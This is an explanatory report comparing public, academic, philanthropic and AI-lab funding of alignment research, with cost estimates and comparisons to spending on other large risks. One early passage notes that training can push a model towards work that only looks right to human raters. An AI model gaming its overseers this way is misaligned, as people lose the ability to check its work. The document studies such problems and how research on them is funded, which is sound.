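# Public and academic funding of AI alignment research, and why it trails private labs

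## What is alignment research, and who can pay for it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. The field is young, and in 2014 two small institutes did almost all of the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Since then, AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have hired most of the researchers. They also hold most of the compute, the processing power needed to train models and run experiments on them. Governments and universities fund much of the basic research in other sciences, but they have funded little alignment research.

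### Two kinds of alignment work

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model's outputs score well. Nobody wrote down the rules it follows, so nobody can look them up. When the model processes a sentence, it computes further numbers, layer by layer. Interpretability, a branch of alignment research, is the study of what these numbers represent. A researcher might record them while the model processes thousands of true and false statements, look for a pattern that separates the two, and then alter that pattern to see whether the model's answers change. If they do, the pattern probably helps produce the answers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university research, justified such work in its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) on the grounds that looking inside a model may reveal unexpected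 behaviour that testing from the outside would miss.

The other example concerns supervision. Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a proof or a program too long for any rater to follow, the raters will reward whatever looks right, and training will push the model towards producing work that looks right, whether or not it is. Paul Christiano proposed a project on this problem in 2015, and the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes his summary. He wanted a system's behaviour to depend on what a human operator would have done if involved. He saw two difficulties. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and the operator would need some way to oversee work too complex to reason about unaided.

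The second difficulty is still unsolved. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, seeks oversight methods for settings where people cannot directly judge whether an output is correct or safe, through its programme *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one attempt by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the exchange.

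### How the definition changes the total

AI safety research includes alignment, but also robustness (whether a system keeps working in unusual conditions), misuse, evaluation and security. Many funding figures count all of this, and funders differ on what they include. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave its alignment fund a fairly narrow scope. Under its *Our priority research areas*, a project had to help stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, or help design systems that do not attempt such actions. NSF's 2023 programme was much broader in most respects, allowing work on medical systems, criminal justice and vehicles, but it excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which other funders would count as AI safety.

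Two awards from that NSF programme show how hard it is to decide what counts as alignment research. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois. Their project aims to get language models to respond properly to rare or unfamiliar situations, to make their answers consistent, and to improve "alignment safety", which means matching responses to the user's objectives and in particular avoiding false or misleading ones. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* received $1,499,417 for work on robots that help older people keep living at home. A strict count of alignment funding would include part of the Illinois award and probably exclude the New Hampshire one. Excluding it is arguable, though, since learning what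 people want by watching them is an old alignment topic, and three of the projects funded in 2015 were about it.

These judgements greatly affect estimates of funding for the whole field. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the yearly contribution of academic funding between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do most good, and which supplied much of the field's early funding. The high figure also includes all other academics. The article's best guess is about $1 million a year, but counting a year of the NSF programme raises it to $11 million for 2023.

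### Funders and performers

Research administrators call the institution that carries out research the performer, and it is often not the institution that pays. A university can house a large alignment group that receives no money from the government or from the university itself. Governments, universities (from their own funds), philanthropic funders (private non-profit bodies that make grants) and AI labs all fund alignment research, and each pays for work at other institutions.

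Governments mostly fund universities, but the UK AI Security Institute gave a grant to LawZero, a non-profit, through a public fund. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute's guide to that fund, lists for-profit entities as eligible, along with universities and non-profits.

Philanthropic funders have paid for university groups from the start. The largest in the field, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), paid for an alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* notes that Open Philanthropy also provided $5 million of the $20 million that NSF announced for its 2023 call, so counting the full sum as public spending overstates the public contribution by a third.

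AI labs spend mainly on their own staff, but they also give some money away. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants open to academic labs, graduate students and non-profits. It later put £5.6 million into the UK government's £27 million alignment fund.

Universities' own money is the hardest to see. Some of it goes to small internal awards that get projects started. Pandey's *Safety guarantees and robustness quantification of generative AI models* describes a 2023 seed award from CITRIS, a research institute shared by several University of California campuses, for work on safety guarantees with air-traffic control as the motivating case. Institutes like this often combine university money with state and corporate contributions, so describing the award as university money is only approximate. Universities also contribute to externally funded projects by covering the difference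 whenever a grant is less than the full cost of the research.

Because so much money passes between funders, some of it can be counted twice in a total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, warns of this but describes the overlap as too small to change the overall picture.

### The life of a public grant

Public funders usually award research money through an open call, in which they invite proposals on a stated theme and outside reviewers judge them. The Illinois award came from a call that NSF posted on 27 February 2023, with deadlines of 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, some of up to $800,000 over at most three years and others of up to $1.5 million over at most four. Only American universities and non-profits could apply, so the AI labs could not apply to do the work.

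Applicants wrote a project description of up to 15 pages. It had to state what "safe" meant for their system and how they would show that the system met that standard. NSF returned proposals that lacked these sections without reviewing them. For each remaining proposal, an NSF programme officer chose reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts, who judged its intellectual merit, its likely benefit to society and the soundness of its safety and validation plans. The officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to a division director. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay, but it could only observe the process and read the unattributed reviews.

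NSF tries to answer applicants within six months of the deadline. A separate office then checks the budget and issues the award, formally to the university rather than the professor who wrote the proposal. NSF made a first batch of awards worth $10.9 million. The New Hampshire grant began on 30 August 2024, seven and a half months after the second deadline, which was presumably the deadline for its proposal.

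Next the university takes its overhead. This charge, which NSF calls indirect costs, pays for things that no single project can claim as its own: buildings, electricity, libraries, the staff who handle contracts and accounts. Universities normally express it as a percentage of the direct costs, meaning the salaries, computing and travel of the project itself. If *D* stands for the direct costs and *r* for the overhead rate, the total *T* is

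*T* = *D* × (1 + *r*).

NSF capped *T* at $800,000 but set no limit on *r*. Large American research universities commonly negotiate rates above 50 per cent with the federal government. At a rate of 55 per cent, for example, an $800,000 grant leaves about $516,000 for the research, or $172,000 a year over three years. Some philanthropic funders cap the rate at 15 per cent, which would leave about $696,000. The university's buildings cost the same in both cases, so under the 15 per cent cap it has to find the other $180,000 elsewhere. The real calculation is more complicated because universities exempt some items, such as large equipment, from the charge.

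The research starts only after that. Zhao and Zhang planned to develop measures of inconsistency and falsehood that a computer can calculate from a model's output, without human raters, and to test them with open-source software. Investigators must send NSF annual reports, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a short summary for the public. Their papers must also acknowledge the funders. Machine-learning conferences take roughly four months to review a submission. If the call takes three months, the decision takes six, and recruiting students and getting results takes perhaps a year, the first paper might appear two years after the funder announces the programme. A three-year project submitted by the first deadline and approved on NSF's target date would finish in late 2026.

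Public funders can move faster than this. The UK AI Security Institute planned its 2025 round so that applicants who met the 10 September deadline would hear a week later whether they were shortlisted. Shortlisted applicants would then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor from the institute and get a decision between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. The round drew more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. But the institute pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries for a month or two while it waits, but a new non-profit may struggle to.

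### Who paid first

Philanthropists organised the field's first open call for research proposals. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then announced a $10 million donation for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000. The funded projects extended well beyond alignment to autonomous weapons, legal liability and the economic effects of AI.

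Open Philanthropy described several problems with the grant. The institute had to distribute Musk's money in equal parts over three years, which would have made it almost impossible to spend in full if any projects ran for only one or two. The institute capped overhead at 15 per cent, and some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities. It also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly why. It thought this might also help explain why deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

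The money was slow to reach researchers, too. The institute expected most projects to start by September 2015. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumes that the teams spent nothing that year and only 37 per cent of their grants in 2016, because money takes several months to get through a university's administration.

University centres came next, again with philanthropic money. The 2015 round included $1.5 million for a strategy centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy (2016) lists Russell's other funding at the time: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust,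 a British charity. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, because it was months away and competition for such grants made success doubtful. It also knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon. It added $200,000 in 2019 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and later renewed the founding grant at $11,955,246 over a further five years.

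The usual figure for the whole field in 2017, about $9 million, comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. It was a forecast published that February. The article calls its 2017 data "a very loose guess", and its charts put the year at $10.5 million. Its figures for technical work in 2016 are a little firmer, and they show that the labs did not yet dominate the field, with $1.84 million at non-profits, $1.6 million in industry and $1.22 million at universities. The industry figure also makes the labs' share of the work look larger than it was, because it assumes a cost of $300,000 per researcher. When several key people left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, measured spending jumped although the same people were doing the work.

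The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that by 2019 the effective altruism movement alone was spending about $40 million a year on AI safety. The philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports both figures, which are too rough and too different in scope to give a growth rate.

Government money hardly appears in any of these early counts, partly because of how people counted. The 2017 article included only organisations that set out to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, where public grants would have been. Some public funding did exist close to the field, such as Russell's DARPA money. But no government had yet issued a funding call like the one in 2015, and NSF's came eight years later, with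 a philanthropic funder paying a quarter of the cost.

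## How much do governments, universities, philanthropies and AI labs spend on it?

Philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. AI labs probably spent more, although none of them publishes the figure, and governments spent far less. Almost all of these numbers are estimates, and the people who make them disagree about what to count. Safety researchers' salaries clearly belong in the total, but it is less clear whether to include the chips that run their experiments, which may well cost more than the researchers do.

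### The 2023 estimates

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, by Stephen McAleese, tries to cover every kind of funder. It estimates that in 2023 AI labs spent about $32 million on AI safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, and academia spent about $11 million, nearly all of it from that year's NSF programme.

The labs had published nothing he could add up, so he asked what their safety teams would cost if they were non-profits. For each company he multiplied the size of the team, *n*, by the median salary, *s*, and doubled the result:

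cost = *n* × *s* × 2.

The doubling accounts for what an employer pays on top of salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30 per cent, and offices, travel and compute add more. McAleese chose 2 as a rule of thumb after looking at the tax returns of two alignment non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

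He guessed that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 5 to 20 people on safety, Anthropic 10 to 40, and Conjecture, a small start-up, 5 to 15. He then combined these ranges in a simulation. The lowest values for the four companies add up to about $12 million and the highest to about $73 million. His final range is narrower because the four teams are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. His table also puts the cost of an Anthropic researcher at $600,000, although doubling the $360,000 salary gives $720,000, but this error is minor compared with the uncertainty about team size.

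Compute matters much more, because McAleese's multiplier is based on non-profits, which can't afford as much compute as the labs use. For this reason, he thought his total was probably too low.

His academic figure leaves out university research funded by philanthropists linked to effective altruism, and he was fairly sure that they funded most of the university groups he knew of. The figure therefore covers only what academia and its public funders contribute, and understates how much alignment research universities carry out.

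McAleese chose a cautious estimate but also cites a much more generous one, on which academia contributes about as much to AI safety as the whole effective altruism movement. The argument is that universities do a lot of research on related topics, such as making models transparent or robust, and that even a steep discount for relevance leaves a large sum. The result depends on the size of that discount, and nobody has measured how much of the related research helps with alignment.

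Philanthropic funders spent more than either in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million. Together they gave roughly $80 million, two and a half times McAleese's figure for the labs.

### Philanthropic money in 2025 and 2026

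Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest philanthropic funder. Its website lists 226 AI safety grants for 2025, worth about $400 million, which cover policy work and training as well as technical research. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical research alone, up from $46 million in 2024.

Alexander Berger explains the jump in the letter by saying that better models had made safety experiments more practical by early 2025, and that his staff had concluded the field was now shorter of money and people than of promising ideas. They issued a detailed call for technical proposals and changed their approval process to move faster.

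The $400 million is probably too low. Berger counts more than 200 technical grants, so the other $243 million would have to come from at most 25 of the 226 listed grants, an average of at least $9.7 million each. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the website omits some grants.

Some expect Coefficient to give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. That is possible, but it should not be treated as a plan. Nearly every Coefficient fund had a bigger budget for 2026, but in March 2026 Berger warned that the large increase he hoped for in AI giving might not come that year. His staff had to choose between giving more to existing organisations and helping to start new ones, and he preferred long-term growth if the two conflicted.

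The figures for other funders are shakier:

- Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling six months' growth gives about $350 million for 2026, but one or two large gifts could produce the same jump.
- The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the middle of the year. The usual guess of $250 million for AI safety includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.
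- Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans $100 million for 2026. Part of its AI money goes to research on the welfare of AI systems, which few people would call alignment.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

Including the smaller funders, the total for 2025 comes to about $550 million. The 2026 total would be about $1.8 billion if every forecast came true, or $1.2 billion if Coefficient's AI giving stayed at its 2025 level.

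Much of this money does not go to alignment research. Technical grants made up about two-fifths of Coefficient's listed AI safety giving in 2025. If other funders divided their money the same way, philanthropists spent roughly $220 million on technical safety research that year.

### What the labs disclose

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did warn in the draft that such research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

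Outsiders have therefore counted people instead. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many staff worked on safety. They declined to answer, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at the four labs, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

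Glass.ai used a wide definition that included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are outsiders paid for reporting flaws. But a search of public profiles misses people who do not describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of every key team's work, and that a count of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

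McAleese counted far fewer researchers than Glass.ai. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, out of about 600 worldwide. He counted another 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. Much of the difference comes from his definition, which included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability.

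Readers of McAleese's analysis thought its headcounts for the labs were too low. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noted that McAleese had always revised his figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that he might be missing a third to a half of the field. McAleese accepted that he could be undercounting fast-growing labs, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

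These counts cast some doubt on the common view that most alignment researchers work at AI labs. McAleese's list has about 130 people in university groups and 85 at the three largest labs. Replacing his 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would still give the labs only about two-fifths of the total. The labs may have a majority if Anthropic's objection is right and also applies to its rivals, but nobody has shown this.

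The labs' advantage in compute is much clearer. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also noted that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so its share of compute is an imperfect guide to the effort.

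One week at one company is weak evidence, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. If this happens and other labs do the same, these will be the first lab figures that outsiders have checked.

The dollar value of that 6 per cent depends on how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers takes up at most 27 to 38 per cent of its compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If the remaining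 $5.5 billion to $6.5 billion all went to AI research, 6 per cent would be about $330 million to $390 million in six months.

The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic's staff use some of that compute for purposes other than research. It could also be higher, because the customers' share is a maximum and the 6 per cent excludes work that serves both ends. Even half of the estimate, over six months, would exceed Coefficient's technical grants for all of 2025.

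In 2023, according to Gan, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. This is less than it sounds, because its compute has since grown so much. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 per cent of the later one. The pledge was larger if "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as it may have. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible within a year.

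Publications are another way to gauge how much effort AI labs put into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. It uses a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work is about safety, then fits a trend for each company. Safety's share fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

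This does not show that budgets shifted. A title gives limited information about a paper, and a short post counts as much as a two-year project. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which research to feature on their websites, whereas Google DeepMind's index lists papers more or less as they come out. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more.

### A rough estimate for the labs

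A rough total needs two parts, people and compute. Let *n* be the number of safety staff, *c* the yearly cost of each, *B* the labs' yearly bill for research compute, and *f* the fraction of it that goes to safety. Then

lab spending = *n* × *c* + *f* × *B*.

If each of Glass.ai's 373 people costs $1 million a year, the total before compute is $373 million. A starting point for compute is the $5 billion that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Each 1 per cent of that adds $50 million, so Anthropic's 6 per cent would add $300 million, for a total of $673 million.

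Anthropic's spending suggests that $1 million is a reasonable cost per person. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Dividing the remaining $5.3 billion by the 5,300 people the company employed in late 2026 gives about $1 million each. Some of that money wasn't spent on staff, but the company also had fewer people in 2025, so the errors partly cancel.

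Safety researchers may cost more than the average employee. Coefficient Giving, which competes with the labs for them, says they could earn millions of dollars a year at the labs. Shares make their cost harder to estimate. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average. Most of that value probably comes from the rise in the share price, which cost the company no cash and funded no extra research.

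High pay also inflates any comparison between labs and other institutions, as it did in the early counts of the field.

The cost of compute is the larger uncertainty, because the $5 billion covers one company in 2024, while the 373 people worked at four companies in 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. Its research compute therefore cost about $8 billion in 2025 and would cost about $25 billion in 2026 if the split stayed the same.

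These figures give a wide range of possible totals:

| Case | Safety staff | Cost per person | Research compute | Share for safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 85 | $600,000 | $5 billion | 1% | $101 million |
| Middle | 373 | $1 million | $5 billion | 6% | $673 million |
| Wide | 746 | $2 million | $25 billion | 6% | about $3 billion |

The narrow case uses McAleese's staff numbers for the three largest labs. The wide case assumes that Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff and that OpenAI devotes the same share of its research compute to safety as Anthropic does, though OpenAI has never claimed to.

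The narrow case is hard to believe because it allows only $50 million for safety compute across all the labs. Anthropic's 6 per cent alone would exceed that if the company had spent just an eighth of its 2025 compute bill on research. The wide case is more plausible than it looks because it leaves out the compute of every lab except OpenAI.

All three cases exclude the cost of running models safely. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports what OpenAI said in August 2026 about its new monitoring. A 20% overhead on a $5 billion compute bill would be $1 billion, more than the total in the middle case. Monitoring is not research, so it does not belong in an alignment total, but a lab that wanted to report a large safety budget could include it.

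### Which comparisons hold up

The table below compares the estimates. Its government figure for 2025–26 is deliberately high. It includes an assumed $300,000 for each of the 50 technical staff McAleese lists at the UK AI Security Institute, the UK's whole £27 million alignment fund as if it were all spent in one year, and $10 million for a year of NSF's programme at its 2023 rate.

| Source of money | Year | Figure | What it counts | Reliability |
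|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 2023 | $10 million | One NSF programme, including Open Philanthropy's quarter | Good for the programme, but omits all others |
| Governments | 2025–26 | about $60 million | UK institute's technical staff, UK alignment fund, one year of NSF's programme | Rough; omits other countries and programmes |
| Universities | 2023 | about $1 million (range $220,000 to $64 million) | Academic work outside NSF's programme, including some government-funded PhDs | A guess |
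| Philanthropic funders | 2023 | about $80 million | AI safety grants by three large funders | Fairly good |
| Philanthropic funders | 2025 | about $550 million | AI safety grants, including policy and training | Fair for Coefficient, weaker for the rest |
| Coefficient Giving alone | 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety grants | Good; the funder's own figure |
| Philanthropic funders | 2026 | $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion | Expected AI safety grants | Weak |
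| AI labs | 2023 | $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million) | Safety teams, with little compute | Weak |
| AI labs | 2024–26 | about $670 million (range $100 million to $3 billion) | Safety staff and research compute | Weak; depends on the assumptions above |

Labs outspend governments under almost any reasonable assumptions. In the middle case they spend about eleven times as much. Even if the public programmes missing from the table spend as much as those in it, which would bring the government total to $120 million, the labs' middle figure is still more than five times larger. Governments spend more only if the narrow case is right, which would require the labs to use less compute for safety than Anthropic's own figures imply.

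The lab figure covers AI safety broadly, while the government figure stays closer to alignment. Counting government spending just as broadly would probably narrow the gap, but it would not close it. Closing it would require several hundred million dollars more in government spending, and the British government announced only £100 million for the taskforce that preceded its AI Security Institute.

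It is less clear whether labs spend more than philanthropies. For 2025, the middle case puts lab spending slightly above the philanthropic total of $550 million, the narrow case far below it, and the wide case far above it. A difference of a few hundred people's pay or a few percentage points of compute is enough to change the ranking. The totals also aren't directly comparable, because more than half of the philanthropic money may go to policy, training and other work that the labs' estimate leaves out.

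The labs probably spend more than philanthropists on technical research alone. Philanthropists gave perhaps $220 million to it in 2025, and the estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute for the first half of 2026 is higher, even without salaries. This conclusion depends heavily on including compute. Measured by headcount, the philanthropically funded side of the field looks much stronger, because many of the 600 researchers on McAleese's list work at non-profits and universities that depend on grants.

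No reliable figure exists for how much of their own money universities spend on alignment. McAleese's guess does not separate university money from government scholarships.

### How much governments spend on AI research of all kinds

The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 2021, a national commission had recommended $16 billion for fiscal 2025. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, but that figure counts money that investors put into companies, much of which never pays for research.

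A lab's research spending is a fairer comparison. By the figures above, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025, well over twice the federal total, not counting its researchers' pay. Alignment would therefore be a small item in public budgets even if governments gave it the same priority as the labs do.

Governments seem to devote a much smaller share of their AI research funding to alignment than Anthropic devotes of its research compute to safety. At $10 million a year, NSF's programme would have taken 0.3 per cent of the US government's $3.3 billion non-defence AI research budget for 2025, or 1 per cent of the roughly $1 billion that NSF spends on computer science. If the government had devoted 6 per cent of that $3.3 billion to safety, as Anthropic did with its research compute, it would have spent about $200 million, more than Coefficient gave in technical grants. Some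 public money reaches alignment under other names. In 2022, for example, the British government's main research funder announced £117 million for AI doctoral centres, with "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of several priorities, and some of those students will have worked on alignment. But the unlabelled work would have to be many times larger than the labelled work to bring the government share close to Anthropic's.

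## How does the spending compare with that on other large risks, and how much would be justified?

Governments spend about $60 million a year on AI safety, on a generous count. NASA spends about five times as much on finding and deflecting asteroids, and the mostly wealthy members of the International Energy Agency together spend about 450 times as much on energy research. Including money from AI labs and philanthropists makes these gaps much smaller. These comparisons don't show how much a government should spend, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how far research would reduce that likelihood. Economists' estimates of both are still very rough.

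### What other risks receive

For climate change, the best official figures cover energy research. Public budgets for energy research, development and demonstration in IEA countries reached an estimated $26.8 billion in 2024, according to GreentechLead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation*. Some of this money goes to fossil fuels, and some pays for demonstration projects, such as the first full-size plant of a new type, which cost far more than laboratory work. The total excludes companies' own research and China, which is not an IEA member. EERA, an alliance of European energy research organisations, describes China's public spending as comparable to Europe's, at $19 billion in 2024. IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* notes that a significant share of the Chinese total comes from state-owned companies, so "public" covers somewhat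 different spending there. Public spending on energy research fell in 2025, according to Latief (2026), in *Energy innovation funding going through transition says IEA*.

Research is a tiny part of what the world spends on clean energy. The IEA expected investment in renewables, grids, storage, nuclear power and similar technology to reach $2.2 trillion in 2025, according to Axios' *Global clean-energy investment doubles fossil fuels* (2025). Most of this money goes to equipment. Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025* puts spending on solar power alone at about $365 billion a year.

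For pandemics, the closest parallel to an alignment fund is CEPI, an international coalition that pays for vaccine development with money mostly from governments and some from foundations. It is seeking $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year, for a five-year strategy starting in 2027, according to THISDAY's *CEPI Unveils Five-Year Strategy to Strengthen Global Pandemic Preparedness, Seeks $2.5bn Investment* (2026). That figure is a target for only one organisation, and national health agencies fund far more research on infectious disease.

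NASA's planetary defence budget was $296.7 million in fiscal 2024, and the agency requested $304.2 million for fiscal 2026, according to its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Most of the money goes to building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress gave the telescope $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the White House had requested. A House committee has proposed $283.7 million for fiscal 2027, according to the American Geophysical Union (2026).

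Work to prevent nuclear war gets very little philanthropic money. Foundations gave very roughly $30 million to $50 million a year to nuclear security in the early 2020s, mostly for policy work. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest donors, has since stopped funding it. Governments spend far more. The US energy department's non-proliferation programme alone costs over $2 billion a year.

The US National Cancer Institute had a budget of about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Cancer is not the same kind of catastrophic risk, but this budget shows what a mature research field costs.

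| Risk | Research only, per year | All spending, per year | Year and source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about $950 million | about $1.3 billion | 2024–26; governments, philanthropists and labs; rough estimates |
| Climate change | $26.8 billion | $2.2 trillion | Research: 2024, public, IEA countries. All: 2025, public and private, worldwide |
| Pandemics | $500 million | no comparable total | CEPI's target from 2027; mainly public, some philanthropic |
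| Asteroids | $41 million | $297 million | Fiscal 2024; US government only. Research excludes the telescope |
| Nuclear war | no reliable split | $30–50 million philanthropic, over $2 billion public | Early 2020s; public figure is one US programme |
| Cancer | $7.2 billion | about $209 billion | Research: fiscal 2024, one US agency. All: US cancer care in 2020, public and private |

Mixing the two columns can produce misleading ratios. Climate research gets about 28 times as much money as AI safety research. Dividing all clean-energy investment by AI safety research funding gives a ratio of about 2,300, but this compares spending on building things like solar farms with spending on research. Using the $3.3 trillion in the title of the IEA's *Global energy investment set to rise to $3.3 trillion in 2025* would give an even higher ratio, but a third of that money pays for coal, oil and gas.

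Whether AI safety or asteroid defence gets more money depends on which column is used. Government spending on AI safety is less than NASA's whole planetary defence budget, but more than the $41 million left after paying for the telescope.

### Why a small budget does not prove neglect

People who want more money for alignment often point to how little it gets. There is a good argument behind this. Researchers tend to try the cheapest and most promising ideas first, so an extra million dollars probably achieves more in a small field than in a large one. Effective altruists usually write the benefit of an extra dollar as a product, which for a catastrophic risk comes to

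benefit = *L* × *δ* × *η* ÷ *X*.

Here *L* is the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens, and *δ* is the probability that it happens. *X* is current spending, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. A small *X* makes an extra dollar more valuable, but the dollar is still wasted if *δ* or *η* is close to zero.

Asteroids show how much these other factors matter. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) puts the yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000, and that of a smaller one that causes mass casualties in one area at 1 in 20,000. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, or about 1 in 1,000 a year. That is about 700 times the chance of an impact that might end civilisation, so spending in proportion to risk would put about $200 billion a year towards AI risk.

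But NASA knows which methods to fund. Telescopes find the asteroids, astronomers calculate their orbits, and with enough warning a spacecraft can push a dangerous one aside. NASA tested this on a harmless asteroid in 2022 and changed its path. Chevalier thinks agencies may eventually be almost certain of deflecting any asteroid they detect years ahead. No alignment method offers anything close to that certainty.

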